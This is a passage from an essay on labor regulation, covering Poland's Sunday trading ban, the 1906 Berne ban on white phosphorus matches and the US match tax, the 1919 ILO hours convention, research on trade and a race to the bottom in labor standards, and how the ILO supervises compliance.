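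An amendment signed in October 2021 closed the loophole from the following February by requiring shops using the exemption to earn at least 40% of their monthly revenue from postal services. A supermarket that sold a million złoty of groceries a month would need about 667,000 złoty of postal income. Inspectors could now check a supermarket's accounts instead of arguing about whether it was really a post office. Notes from Poland reported that the finance ministry also told businesses that wanted to keep using the exemption to record each outlet's monthly sales separately. This made it harder for a chain to hide a supermarket's figures among those of its other branches.

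Poland's Sunday trading ban still had 32 exemptions in late 2026, according to TVN24's *Zakupy w grudniu. Pierwsza taka niedziela od sierpnia* (2026), and fines ran from 1,000 to 100,000 złoty. In a survey reported by Infor.pl's *Czy zniesienie zakazu handlu w niedzielę w 2027 r. jest realne?*, 56% of respondents had bought groceries on a restricted Sunday in the previous three months. Infor.pl presents this as evidence that people get around the ban, but by far the most common place to shop was an owner-run store, which the law deliberately allows. Shops could also legally sell through delivery apps if a courier did the work. Rzeczpospolita's *Dwie niedziele handlowe w miesiącu?* relays a report that retailers might next try to use the rules for farmers' direct sales.

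Parliament had added an eighth trading Sunday by then, but a bill to allow two a month had been stuck since 2024. A committee meeting on November 6, 2026 was cancelled, and another on November 17 was broken off. The bill's sponsor, Ryszard Petru, asked for shops to open on December 27 as a stopgap, but Money.pl's *Sklepy staną na cztery dni. Ministra nie pozostawia złudzeń* (2026) reported that the labor minister had confirmed they would stay shut. Shops would therefore be closed for four days in a row, the longest closure since the ban began. Even if the bill passed, President Karol Nawrocki might veto it. Wprost's *Dwie niedziele handlowe co miesiąc?* notes that he had promised Solidarity as a candidate that he would protect the ban, and that overriding him would take a three-fifths majority.

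### Who gains when shops close?

Critics say that closing laws protect established shops at the expense of customers. The 1904 Act is open to this charge because it gave the vote only to shopkeepers. Customers could object, but neither they nor the assistants whose hours were at stake could vote. Two-thirds of a town's grocers could use the Act to stop a newcomer whose only advantage was staying open late.

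There is also some evidence that restrictions help small shops. *After work shopping?* (Paul 2015) followed German households as states deregulated shop hours at different times. It found that people became more likely to have a job, mostly one with very short part-time hours, but that workers in small firms probably became less likely to work. Earlier theoretical models found that deregulation favors large stores, but Wenzel shows that an independent shop competing with a chain may choose longer hours and gain if its costs are not much higher than the chain's.

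Large retailers also disagree with one another. In Poland, food chains were content with the Sunday trading ban in 2026, while clothing and electronics chains wanted more trading Sundays, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sklepy znów będą otwarte w niedzielę?* (2026). One likely reason is that people who cannot buy food on Sunday buy it on Saturday, but people who miss an afternoon of browsing for clothes may not do it another day.

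Customers' views are harder to interpret than either side suggests. In the survey reported by Infor.pl, 31% wanted to abolish the ban and 48% wanted to keep, tighten or extend it. In another, 60.5% wanted more trading Sundays, although only 27.5% wanted shops to open every Sunday. These results are compatible because the first survey did not offer the option of keeping the ban with more exceptions. Many Poles seem to accept some inconvenience for the sake of shop workers, but less than the present law imposes. Hungarians accepted even less, and their government repealed a Sunday ban in 2016 after persistent protests, according to 4liberty.eu's *Retail opening hours in Europe*, a review that is critical of such rules.

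The objection is therefore strong against a rule that shopkeepers write for themselves, but weaker against one that a legislature adopts to give workers a common day off. Employment figures do not measure the value of that day. A government could also protect workers while letting shops open, and Petru's bill tries to do this with double pay for Sunday work and at least two free Sundays a month for each worker. The unions oppose it because they think Sunday work would not be voluntary in practice. An inspector can easily see whether a shop is open, but would find it much harder to tell whether a shop assistant had felt free to refuse the shift.

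## Why did the 1906 ban on white phosphorus matches work?

A chemist could test a match for white phosphorus months after it left the factory, even in another country. Shop closing rules were harder to enforce because an inspector could catch a shop breaking them only while it was open. In September 1906, seven European governments signed a convention in Berne, Switzerland, to ban matches made with white phosphorus. Most other countries that made matches later joined the convention or passed similar laws.

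White phosphorus let a match light on any rough surface, but it gave off fumes where workers mixed the paste, dipped the splints and packed the boxes. Bureau of Labor (1910) gives the usual theory of the disease that followed, which is that phosphorus got into decayed teeth and inflamed the jaw, which slowly died and drained away as pus. Doctors called the disease phosphorus necrosis and workers called it phossy jaw. One dipper in Maine lost his whole lower jaw in 1879 and ate no solid food for the remaining 22 years of his life. *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (Devlin, 2023) notes that the victims were often young women.

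A safe substitute had existed since the late 1890s. The French government ran the country's match factories as a monopoly, so it had to compensate the workers it poisoned, and it set its experts to find an alternative. They found phosphorus sesquisulfide, a compound of phosphorus and sulfur that also makes matches that strike anywhere but does not cause the disease. France, which had no domestic competitors to consider, banned white phosphorus in 1897.

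Private manufacturers did have rivals. In the United States, the president of a match company said the safe match cost less than 5% more to make. One company, probably the Diamond Match Company, which held the patent, had already sold thousands of boxes of safe matches. But buyers knew nothing about the disease and would not pay extra, so the company went back to white phosphorus.

### Why governments gave up on safer factories

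Most governments first tried to make the work safer by requiring ventilation, separate rooms, mouthwash and dental inspections. Some also limited the amount of phosphorus in the paste. These rules reduced the disease but did not end it, and officials had trouble counting the cases. Workers who fell ill usually left, and those who stayed were afraid of losing their jobs if they talked. In Germany, inspectors found cases that manufacturers, doctors and patients had concealed. In the United States, government agents inquired mostly inside 15 factories and found 16 cases. John B. Andrews, who wrote the Bureau of Labor report, found 82 by visiting workers' homes around three of those factories. Andrews was secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation, a reform group that soon campaigned for a ban, but he checked some of the accounts he heard against hospital records.

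Even full compliance with the rules might not have prevented the disease. In Denmark, an unusually large share of the cases came from one factory that had followed the rules fully. The Danish government banned white phosphorus matches in 1874, to prevent fires and suicides as well as the disease, and Denmark had no known case in the next 35 years.

The safety rules also changed what some manufacturers wanted. Commercial interests in Belgium blocked a ban in 1880. By 1895, after five years under rules they found irksome, Belgian manufacturers favored a ban, as long as other countries adopted one too.

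### Waiting for Japan

Switzerland had tried to arrange international labor rules since 1881 without success. Reformers then founded a private body, the International Association for Labour Legislation, which opened an office in Basel in 1901. The association chose to start with subjects on which governments seemed most likely to agree, according to a Belgian government memorandum in the Kamer der Volksvertegenwoordigers' *Ontwerp van wet houdende goedkeuring van de internationale Overeenkomst betreffende verboden nachtarbeid* (1907). These were white phosphorus and women's night work, and the association asked the Swiss government to call a conference.

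The conference met in Berne in May 1905 and drafted the terms of two treaties. In a question to the Home Secretary, Sir Charles Dilke, a British member of Parliament, described the phosphorus draft as conditional on the assent of every country represented and of Japan (Hansard, 1905). The British delegates had abstained on both drafts.

Japan mattered because it exported so many matches. Its exports in 1907 were worth about $5 million, nearly as much as American output in 1905. It dominated the Chinese market and shared the Indian one with Sweden. Manufacturers in Bohemia, then part of Austria, had long wanted to stop using white phosphorus but feared foreign competition, particularly from Japan. Sweden's upper house had resisted a total ban in 1897 partly because it would cripple the export trade. Sweden eventually stopped selling white phosphorus matches at home but kept making them for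 export.

The condition in the 1905 draft, like the New Zealand draper's, let a single holdout block the whole agreement. When diplomats returned to Berne in September 1906, seven governments signed without Japan: Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland (Hansard, 1906). Belgium's government refused, explaining that Japan and some of the countries at the 1905 conference had not accepted the ban. Austria, Hungary, Spain, Britain, Portugal and Sweden did not sign either.

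Signing required very little change from most of the seven countries. Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland had already banned white phosphorus matches, and Luxembourg had no match factories. Only Germany and Italy might have had to change much.

The convention required its members to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. An Italian manufacturer who switched to the substitute would not have to compete with cheaper Japanese matches in Italy, but he could still face them in China, where the convention did not apply. This explains why countries with large export trades were slower to join than countries that mostly supplied themselves.

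Britain had few reasons to fear a ban. Around 1898, three firms employed about 2,900 of its 4,152 match workers, and nobody made matches in their own home, according to the *Report on the Manufacture of Matches*. But the government first chose strict factory rules and gave them about ten years to work, during which cases of phosphorus poisoning kept appearing. In December 1908, Parliament voted unanimously for a ban from January 1910, and Britain joined the convention for the United Kingdom alone, as the UK Treaty Series (1909) shows.

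The convention took effect in January 1912. Countries that joined later were bound after five years, as the entry dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* show. Ten countries had ratified by the First World War. In 1919 the new ILO recommended that all its members join, and 13 more did, including India, Japan and China, as the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reported. Austria joined in 1921 and Belgium in 1922. Sweden banned manufacture in 1920, and China banned white phosphorus in match factories from June 1925, according to Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*. Japan stayed out for more than a decade, but the other countries kept their bans anyway.

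### The American tax

The United States stayed outside the convention and taxed the matches instead. Russia had shown that this could work. It had taxed white phosphorus matches heavily since 1892 and doubled the tax in 1905, and by 1906 only one Russian match in fifty contained the poison. (That is the Bureau of Labor's summary. The production figures it prints elsewhere imply fewer than one in 500.)

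Congress passed *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* in April 1912. From July 1913, manufacturers owed two cents on every hundred white phosphorus matches they made. If safe matches cost 5% more to make, white phosphorus matches would still be cheaper after the tax only if they cost more than 40 cents per hundred to make. At that price, the value of the country's entire 1905 output would equal only about 17 matches per person, so the real cost was certainly far lower, and no manufacturer could pay the tax and compete.

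The Act also made evasion difficult. Manufacturers had to register, post a bond, and put a tax stamp and a factory number on every packet. A manufacturer who tried to defraud the government of the tax could lose his factory. From January 1913, the Act banned imports of white phosphorus matches and required every shipment of foreign matches to have a certificate of inspection from the producing country's government. After January 1, 1914, it also banned exports, so American manufacturers could not keep making white phosphorus matches for foreign buyers, as the Swedes had done after they stopped selling them at home.

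A national law was enough because American manufacturers competed mainly with one another. Match imports in 1908 were worth only about 4% of the country's 1905 match output, and exports about 1%. The number of match factories had also fallen, from 75 in 1870 to 16.

Diamond had already promised in writing to license its patent to other manufacturers on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus. Two other large manufacturers, in Ohio and Pennsylvania, said they would gladly comply with a uniform law. Diamond's offer was useful to reformers, but it could also have been good business, since a ban would have forced every competitor to seek a license. In January 1911, after President Taft publicly asked it to, Diamond gave up the patent, which Ward calls generous. Giving it up removed the most obvious way for Diamond to profit from a ban. It probably also removed an objection in Congress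 to a law that would have made the whole industry depend on one company.

Diamond still had commercial reasons to want the law. It knew how to make safe matches and, if it was the company that had tried to sell them, had learned that customers would not pay more for them. With the tax in place, Diamond could switch without losing those customers. There is less reason to think that it was trying to raise its rivals' costs. Switching required no expensive equipment, so it would not have hurt small factories much more than large ones. Strict factory rules would have served that purpose better, because European governments had found that the cost of dentists, washrooms and approved buildings helped drive small manufacturers out of business.

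People outside the companies also helped bring about the law. The Bureau of Labor's *List of Industrial Poisons* (1912) gives most of the credit to the American Association for Labor Legislation. A later review, *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996), credits the association's lobbying, the physician Alice Hamilton's research and the availability of the substitute.

### The other treaty signed at Berne

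The second Berne convention prohibited night work by women in industrial firms with more than ten workers. It required employers to give these women at least eleven consecutive hours of rest, including the hours from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The drafters fixed those hours so that employers could not get around the ban by organizing shifts, as British mill owners had done with relays.

Thirteen governments signed the convention on women's night work, including Britain, Belgium and Sweden, which had all refused to sign the phosphorus convention. Some had little to change. The British Home Secretary said in 1905 that the proposed limits fell short of existing English law. Others got time to adjust. Countries that did not yet regulate women's night work could allow ten hours' rest instead of eleven for up to three years. Beet-sugar factories and wool combing and spinning mills had ten years to comply,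 while other industries had two. Employers in seasonal trades could also shorten the rest to ten hours on sixty days a year, and employers could suspend the ban in emergencies or to save perishable materials.

Each government was responsible for enforcing the convention at home and would send the others its laws and periodic reports. The Belgian memorandum in the Kamer der Volksvertegenwoordigers praised this as a form of supervision that respected national sovereignty. But a government that read another's reports could not easily tell whether its inspectors visited mills at midnight. Nor did the convention close members' markets to the products of women's night work. A mill outside the agreement could run all night and sell its cloth in any member country, at whatever advantage the extra hours gave it. Even a government that wanted to keep such cloth out could not have identified it by examining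 it, because cloth woven at midnight looks the same as cloth woven at noon. (Whether a country may refuse goods because of how someone made them later became a major question in trade law.)

The night-work convention's longer list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that it did more. Governments may have been quicker to sign it partly because it required less of them and violations would be harder to detect.

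### What mattered most

The cheap substitute, sesquisulfide, probably mattered most, and Switzerland comes close to a test of this. It banned white phosphorus matches from January 1881, before sesquisulfide was available, but people complained so much about the quality of the other matches that the government repealed the ban in 1882. Switzerland banned them again in 1898, after the French discovery, and that ban lasted. Denmark had managed without sesquisulfide, but only because Danes got used to safety matches, which light only on the box.

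Banning the match itself worked better than regulating conditions inside the factory, where breaches and illnesses were easy to hide, because the evidence remained in the match. Countries could also keep out foreign white phosphorus matches, since customs officers could have imports tested. American manufacturers had a substitute for years, but without a law they kept using white phosphorus to save less than 5%.

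Closing markets helped most in countries that sold their matches at home. It did less at first for exporters, but put more pressure on them as more countries joined. According to figures that Ward reproduces, employment in Sweden's phosphorus match factories fell from about 1,200 in 1906–10 to about 600 in 1911–15, although the match industry as a whole grew. The American import ban may have contributed to the decline, since Sweden and Norway had supplied almost two-thirds of American match imports in 1907. The First World War also disrupted trade in those years, so the ban's share of the decline is uncertain.

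Having few producers made agreement easier in Britain and the United States, but it was not essential. Japan eventually joined the ban even though it had 209 match factories with 30,000 workers in 1908.

The convention covered only matches, so it did not protect people who handled white phosphorus in other trades. One British factory that produced white phosphorus reported 11 new cases of phossy jaw between 1915 and 1918. In the United States, Ward found the disease among people who made fireworks for children, and children died from eating some of the fireworks that looked like candy.

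## Did international labor treaties remove the fear of foreign competition?

Working hours are harder to regulate by treaty than matches. A limit on hours affects nearly every industry, and, as with night work, inspecting the goods does not reveal a breach. British mill owners had warned for decades that a shorter working day would lose them trade to foreign competitors.

The argument behind these warnings predates the factory laws. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, credit the French financier and statesman Jacques Necker with setting out the argument's basic logic in 1788. Two countries that both want to improve working conditions are in the same position as the two mills, except that no parliament can bind them both.

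The founders of the ILO made this argument in the preamble to its 1919 constitution, writing that a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions of labor is an obstacle to other nations that want to improve their own. They also appealed to justice and humanity, and held that lasting peace required social justice. An encyclopedia entry in Oxford Public International Law describes the preamble as linking peace between states to peace in labor markets.

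Not all of these reasons require a treaty. A government that shortens hours out of compassion, or to prevent unrest at home, gets much of what it wants whether or not its neighbors follow, but one that holds back because it fears for its exports needs its neighbors to accept the same limit. Support for the ILO in 1919 is therefore poor evidence of how many governments competition was holding back. Their response when the ILO offered them a treaty on hours is somewhat better evidence.

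### The 1919 convention on hours

The conference that met in Washington in October 1919 adopted the ILO's first convention, the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention* (1919). It limited work to eight hours a day and 48 a week in mines, manufacturing, construction and most land transport. Unlike the British factory laws, it covered adult men. It exempted managers, people in confidential posts and businesses that employed only members of one family.

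The convention allowed different ways of arranging the week. A factory that closed early on Saturday could run up to nine hours on other days, so five nine-hour days and a three-hour Saturday were legal. Employers could average shift workers' hours over three weeks. Workers on processes that had to run day and night could average 56 hours a week, or seven eight-hour shifts.

Overtime was a bigger gap. Each government could allow extra hours when business was heavy, after consulting employers' and workers' organizations. It had to set a maximum and require overtime pay of at least one and a quarter times the normal wage, but the convention did not cap that maximum. Suppose one country allowed 100 hours of overtime a year and another allowed 400. Over a fifty-week year, mills in the second country could run six hours a week longer than mills in the first, and both governments would be complying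 with the convention.

Breaches were fairly easy to see inside a factory. Employers had to post working and rest times, and each country had to make it an offence to employ anyone outside the posted working times. British inspectors had relied on the same method since 1844. Employers also had to keep records of overtime. But the inspectors worked for their national governments, so a manufacturer in Lyon who suspected a rival in Milan had to rely on Italian officials.

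### Longer hours for Japan and India

Even perfect enforcement would not have held every manufacturer to the same hours. Under the convention, most Japanese factory workers aged fifteen or over could work 57 hours a week, and those in the raw-silk industry could work 60. Younger workers and underground miners in Japan were limited to 48. In India the limit was 60 hours, and it applied only to mines, some railway work and the factories that Indian law already regulated. The convention set no limit for China, Persia and Siam, although the conference promised to consider one later.

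Most members that ratified had to apply the rules by July 1921. But Greece could wait until July 1924 for its textile mills, shoe factories and many other industries, and Romania could wait until then for everything.

Suppose, as an invented example, that wages make up 30% of the cost of cloth, rent and machinery 20%, and materials the rest. A mill cuts its week from 60 hours to 48 and keeps weekly pay the same. It now makes 20% less cloth, so wages, rent and machinery cost 25% more per yard. Since they were half of the total cost, the cloth costs 12.5% more to make. An Indian mill that stays at 60 hours has no such increase.

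The cost per yard would rise less, by about 7%, if shorter hours left workers less tired and they made 10% more cloth per hour. It would rise by 5% if the owner instead cut weekly pay in proportion to hours, as some British owners did in the 1840s, because only rent and machinery would then cost more per yard. In that case the workers would pay for most of the reform, and foreign competitors would gain much less. How much a country has to fear from foreign competition therefore depends partly on who pays for the standard at home.

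The exceptions may have been worth making. Japan and India might have rejected a 48-hour limit outright, and the convention still required some changes of both. Japan, for example, had to extend its factory law from workplaces with fifteen workers to those with ten. A 57-hour limit was also better for competitors than no limit. But a European cotton spinner who feared competition from Asian mills in 1918 would still have had little reason to feel safe in 1921.

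### Who had to go first

The convention came into force in June 1921, after two countries had ratified it, or accepted it as legally binding. After that, each country that ratified was bound from the day the ILO registered its ratification, whether or not its competitors had ratified. This avoided the weakness of the 1905 draft on matches, which Japan alone could have blocked. But it also meant that a country ratifying the convention had no assurance that its competitors would be bound too.

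A country that ratified at the start took a long-term risk, because it could not begin to withdraw until June 1931 and withdrawal took another year. A government could suspend the rules during a war or other emergency that endangered national safety, but a slow loss of export orders would hardly have qualified.

The convention also did not protect its members' home markets, unlike the match convention. Unless a country that ratified used tariffs or other measures of its own, its mills had to compete at home and abroad with cloth from countries that had not ratified. A government that worried mainly about competition would therefore have done best to wait until its rivals had ratified, and rivals that thought the same way would have waited too.

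By 2013, more than ninety years after the conference, 52 countries, a minority of the world's states, had ratified the convention, and one of them, New Zealand, had withdrawn. Ratifications do not measure how long people worked, since countries can adopt a 48-hour week without ratifying the convention or ratify it without enforcing the limit. Governments may also have stayed out for reasons unrelated to trade, such as a dislike of the overtime rules. Still, a treaty with so many countries outside it could not have assured manufacturers that their foreign rivals worked under the same limit.

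### Trade and labor laws before 1914

Manufacturers may not have needed that assurance. *Riding the Wave of Trade* (Huberman and Meissner, 2010) finds that in the decades before 1914, when there was no ILO, countries that traded heavily were, if anything, quicker to pass labor laws. They should have been slower if low standards abroad prevented reform at home.

They studied five kinds of law, listed in their VoxEU summary: factory inspection, minimum ages for child workers, maximum hours for women, limits on women's night work, and compensation for accidents. They compared countries in pairs, year by year. For France and Belgium, for example, they examined whether Belgium adopted a law that France already had, and whether trade between the two made this more likely. They counted each pair in both directions, because one country may copy the other without being copied itself.

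Trade helped spread labor laws. Huberman and Meissner conclude that access to markets was an important way to encourage other countries to adopt them. The effect was strong in the core of Europe, where countries sold one another different varieties of the same kinds of goods, and weak in the New World, which exported more uniform products.

One plausible explanation is that a farmer whose wheat is unwelcome in one country can sell it in another at about the same price, while a firm that makes patterned cloth for French shops may have nowhere else to sell it. The cloth maker's government therefore has more reason to care what the French think. Producers of distinctive goods can also raise their prices a little without losing all their customers, which makes a labor law less dangerous for them.

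Huberman and Meissner suggest that trade and social protection can grow together even without a multilateral institution. This challenges the ILO's founding argument, but the evidence has limits. They dated the adoption of laws, not their enforcement, and Britain's early factory laws show that a law can have little effect without inspectors. The laws on hours and night work in their study covered women. A general eight-hour day would have cost employers much more, and countries that copied a neighbor's rule on child labor might still have resisted it.

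### Do governments match one another's lower standards?

Researchers have much better data on recent decades, but they disagree about what it shows. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) examined 135 countries over 17 years and found that countries tended to cut their labor standards when others did. The pattern was clearer in enforcement than in laws.

An earlier version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), describes the method, using a slightly different sample of 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. Davies and Vadlamannati used the political scientist Layna Mosley's index of workers' collective rights, such as the rights to form unions, bargain and strike. The index covers 37 types of violation, both in a country's laws and in what employers and officials did. For each country and year, they averaged the scores of all the other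 countries, giving large economies more weight because they attract more investment. They tested whether the country's own score moved with that average, after allowing for its income, growth, politics and previous score.

They found that if every other country's score fell by one point, a country's own score fell by about 0.41. A typical fall of 2.4 points in the average score abroad would therefore lower a country's score by about one point, or 3.8% of the mean. The effect was stronger among countries whose standards were already low, where a typical fall elsewhere in the group reduced a country's score by 5.1%. In the half with higher standards, only enforcement responded to changes elsewhere in the group, and by less than 1%.

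These estimates suggest that governments keep respectable laws and let employers break them. Repealing the right to strike may attract criticism from abroad, but foreigners are less likely to notice if a government stops investigating when a factory sacks strikers.

However, this result depends heavily on one statistical choice. Davies and Vadlamannati assumed that labor rights around the world followed a steady trend over time. If many governments restricted unions in the same year for a shared reason, such as a recession, a steady trend would not account for it, and the countries could appear to be copying one another. Researchers usually address this by comparing each country only with the average for that year. When Davies and Vadlamannati did this, the result reversed, and countries seemed to raise their standards when others lowered theirs.

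Davies and Vadlamannati argue that the reversal is an artifact, and they have a point. Take three countries of equal size with scores of 10, 20 and 30. The average of the other two is 25 for the first country, 20 for the second and 15 for the third. The country with the highest score has the lowest average among the others because its own score is left out, so a comparison within one year will tend to show a negative relationship even if no government is reacting to any other. This explains why comparing countries within one year, the usual remedy for shared shocks, fails here, but it doesn't show that the original estimate is free of those shocks. They reply that the groups of countries they compared had similar downward trends but different results, which a common trend alone would not produce.

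Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked for the same race to the bottom among countries that compete for export markets and did not find one. They used Mosley's index for 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and a simpler five-level index for 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. Both indexes measured whether workers could use their rights in practice.

They mainly changed who counts as a competitor. Their measure treats two countries as close competitors if they export similar products, and it gives more weight to competitors that export a lot of them, so a change in China affects Cambodia more than a change in Cambodia affects China. They also looked only at cases in which competitors' labor rights had worsened overall since the previous year, because a correlation that includes improvements could just as well come from countries matching one another's improvements.

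Two competitors influence each other at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one is responding to the other. To address this, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used the part of each competitor's labor record that they could predict from its level of democracy and its government's ideology. For example, if Vietnam's export rivals elected right-wing governments that weakened unions, Vietnam did not cause those elections, so any later change in Vietnam's labor record is more likely to be a response to its rivals.

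The estimated response was almost exactly zero in the earlier period and slightly negative in the later one, and neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Most alternative versions of the test produced the same result. The one version that showed some sign of a race sorted exports into only ten broad categories, so it could count a wood products exporter and a steel exporter as competitors.

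Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also tested a claim closer to the one in the ILO's preamble. The ILO's founders worried about countries that wanted to improve labor conditions but didn't dare to, a problem economists call regulatory chill. Researchers can't directly observe reforms that didn't happen, but if fear of competitors is holding governments back, some of them should improve labor rights once their competitors have done so. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no sign of this either.

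That is the most direct evidence here against the founders' argument, although it concerns union rights long after 1919. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi note that they did not study wages, hours or safety, and that governments might worry more about imports or foreign investment than exports.

### Investment and the cost of dismissal

The case for a race to the bottom is stronger for investment. Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom?*, studied employment protection, the rules that make it slow or expensive to dismiss workers. The average strictness score for these rules in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, fell from 2.45 in 1985 to 2.04 in 2007. Over the same years, American companies' direct investment in those countries rose from 4.3% of US output to 14.5%.

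Two trends can coincide without one causing the other, so Olney tested the two steps of the argument separately. He found that looser rules in a country increased foreign investment there, especially the more mobile kinds, and that countries undercut one another's rules. Both findings matter because companies could prefer weak rules without any government loosening its rules to attract them.

But strict rules can also keep companies from leaving. Dewit, Görg and Montagna (2003), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, found that companies invested less in countries with stricter employment protection than their own, and that strict protection at home discouraged them from investing abroad. A company that would have to pay large sums to close a plant has a reason to keep it open. A government that loosens its rules may therefore attract some new factories but make it easier for existing ones to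 leave, and a count of new factories would miss any departures.

Davies and Vadlamannati acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about whether investors generally avoid high labor standards. But they add that countries could start competing to lower standards even if investors were indifferent, as long as politicians believed that investors cared. The fear of competition would then be unfounded but still harmful, and a treaty could help just by reducing it.

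### Customers with higher standards

Trade can also push standards up. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, studied 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002. They looked at who bought a country's exports rather than how much it traded. They expected a "California effect", a term from environmental policy for producers adopting a large market's strict rules in order to sell there.

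One study found that developing countries' labor laws and practices tended to improve when they exported more to countries with better labor standards, according to Mosley's summary in a New York Times article quoted by The American Prospect. Davies and Vadlamannati object that the study did not fully account for the possibility that countries' standards influence one another, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

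Some supporting evidence comes from individual factories. *Does Compliance Pay?* (2019) uses data from 36 countries on more than 2,000 factories that supplied retailers. It compares changes in orders at factories that came into compliance with social standards and at those that did not. Coming into compliance was associated with an average increase of 4% in a retailer's yearly purchases from a factory, with a plausible range of 1% to 7%.

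This reward is real but small. A factory with $1 million in orders would gain another $40,000 in orders. Assuming a 10% profit margin, which is not unusual, that is $4,000 a year in extra profit. It might pay for fire extinguishers and better record-keeping, but not for a shorter week at the same pay.

### How the findings fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that the studies measured different things.

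| Study | What it measured | Countries | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huberman and Meissner | Adoption of five labor laws | Europe and the New World before 1914 | Trade helped the laws spread |
| Davies and Vadlamannati | Union rights, in law and in practice | 135 over 17 years | Countries cut standards together, mostly in enforcement |
| Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi | Union rights in practice | 137 and 144 between 1985 and 2010 | No response to export competitors |
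| Olney | Rules on dismissal | OECD members | Looser rules drew investment, and countries undercut one another |
| Greenhill and colleagues | Union rights, in law and in practice | 90 developing countries, 1986–2002 | Rights improved with exports to countries with better standards |

Most of these results could be true of one country at once. A country might export shirts to Europe while competing with its neighbor for a new electronics plant. Its government might pass a law on union rights because European buyers and governments ask for one, but tell its inspectors to leave the electronics plant alone. It might also shorten the notice employers must give before dismissing workers, since investors can calculate the cost of that rule before choosing a site. A researcher who counted laws on union rights would see progress, while one who studied enforcement or dismissal costs would see decline.

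*Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, by Im and McLaren, presents a model in which every country chooses stricter labor standards than it would without trade, because trade makes countries richer and richer people want better working conditions. But when more countries join the world economy, standards may rise or fall, depending on which countries the newcomers compete with. A government could therefore have stricter standards because of trade and still weaken them when a new rival appears.

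The findings of Davies and Vadlamannati remain hard to reconcile with those of Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, because both studies used the same index over much the same years. Some of the difference may be real, since Davies and Vadlamannati looked for competition over investment, and governments may care more about losing a factory than about losing export share. But Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi more carefully separated responses to competitors from other reasons why standards might fall together, so their finding deserves more weight for exports. For investment, Olney's evidence makes a race to the bottom more believable, at least over dismissal rules in rich countries.

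None of the modern studies measured working hours, so they cannot show whether an eight-hour day would have made a country lose its export trade in 1921. They suggest, however, that the fear of foreign competition was too broad. Trade has often accompanied better labor laws, and governments seem to yield to competition mainly on costs that investors can calculate and on enforcement, which outsiders find hard to see.

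Promises to pass laws do little to ensure enforcement. In the 2011 version of their paper, Davies and Vadlamannati found that developing countries that had ratified the ILO's two main conventions on union rights tended to have better labor laws but worse labor practices. Ratification may not have caused the worse practices, since governments with bad records may ratify to look better. Either way, a manufacturer could not tell from the list of ratifying countries whether his foreign rivals were bound by a convention in practice.

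## Can the ILO make states keep the conventions they ratify?

The ILO can question, investigate and condemn a government that breaks a convention it has ratified, but it cannot fine the government or stop its exports. Its procedures start with routine reports and very rarely lead to a resolution asking other states to act. They reveal far more about a country's practices than a list of ratifications does, but any punishment has to come from other governments, which often have reasons to hold back.

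### From reports to inquiries

The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), an advisory opinion on a long dispute inside the ILO, describes how the ILO monitors compliance. Governments report periodically on how they apply the conventions they have ratified, and a Committee of Experts has examined these reports since 1926. The ILO's executive, the Governing Body, appoints the committee's 20 members as individuals. Unions and employers' associations can also send the committee information, which helps because a government is unlikely to report its own violations. The committee makes a "direct request" for more information or on a technical question, and an "observation" when it finds a serious problem.

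Some governments respond with reforms. In 2022 the committee asked Kiribati, a Pacific island state, to amend its law on strikes, and Kiribati later replied that it had done so. Other replies are harder to assess. When the committee asked the Comoros what its strike legislation contained, the government answered that its labor code was adapted to the spirit of the convention. Cuba told another ILO committee that none of its laws prohibited strikes, but that does not establish that a Cuban worker could safely join one. The twenty experts would also struggle to investigate for themselves, because the ILO has 187 member states and 193 conventions, including the new one described in IndustriALL's *ILO Platform Workers Convention 2026 Explained* (2026).

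At the annual conference, the Committee on Standards, made up of government, employer and worker delegates, chooses some of the serious cases for discussion. It can publish conclusions about a government, but it can't order that government to change its law. Employers and workers have to agree on the list of cases, so either group can hold up the whole process.

Unions and employers can also start a case by filing a representation, a formal report that a government is not implementing a convention it has ratified. A separate Committee on Freedom of Association, set up in 1951, handles cases about union rights. It has six members each from the government, employer and worker groups. If it finds a violation, it makes recommendations, and the Governing Body can ask the government to report on what it has done about them.

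The most serious cases begin with a complaint. A government may file one against another government if both have ratified the convention, and conference delegates have also filed complaints, including against Greece and Poland. The Governing Body can then choose to appoint a commission of inquiry. If the commission recommends changes, the governments concerned must say whether they accept them and, if not, whether they will take the complaint to the International Court of Justice. If a government doesn't carry out the recommendations, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution allows the Governing Body to recommend to the conference any action the Governing Body considers "wise and expedient".

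Governments have little incentive to start this process. Suppose shirtmakers in five countries are losing orders to a sixth that jails union leaders. If one of the five governments files a complaint and the sixth country reforms, all five benefit, but only the government that complained has quarreled with a trading partner. Workers' delegates can also file complaints, which reduces this problem because they have less to lose diplomatically. Inquiries are still uncommon. The Court cites five since 1971, or about one a decade, that treated the right to strike as protected. They concerned Greece, Poland, Nicaragua, Zimbabwe and Myanmar.

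A country can avoid this kind of complaint by not ratifying the convention. The United States and Brazil are ILO members but have not ratified Convention No. 87, the main convention on the freedom to form unions, so other governments cannot file such a complaint against them under that convention.

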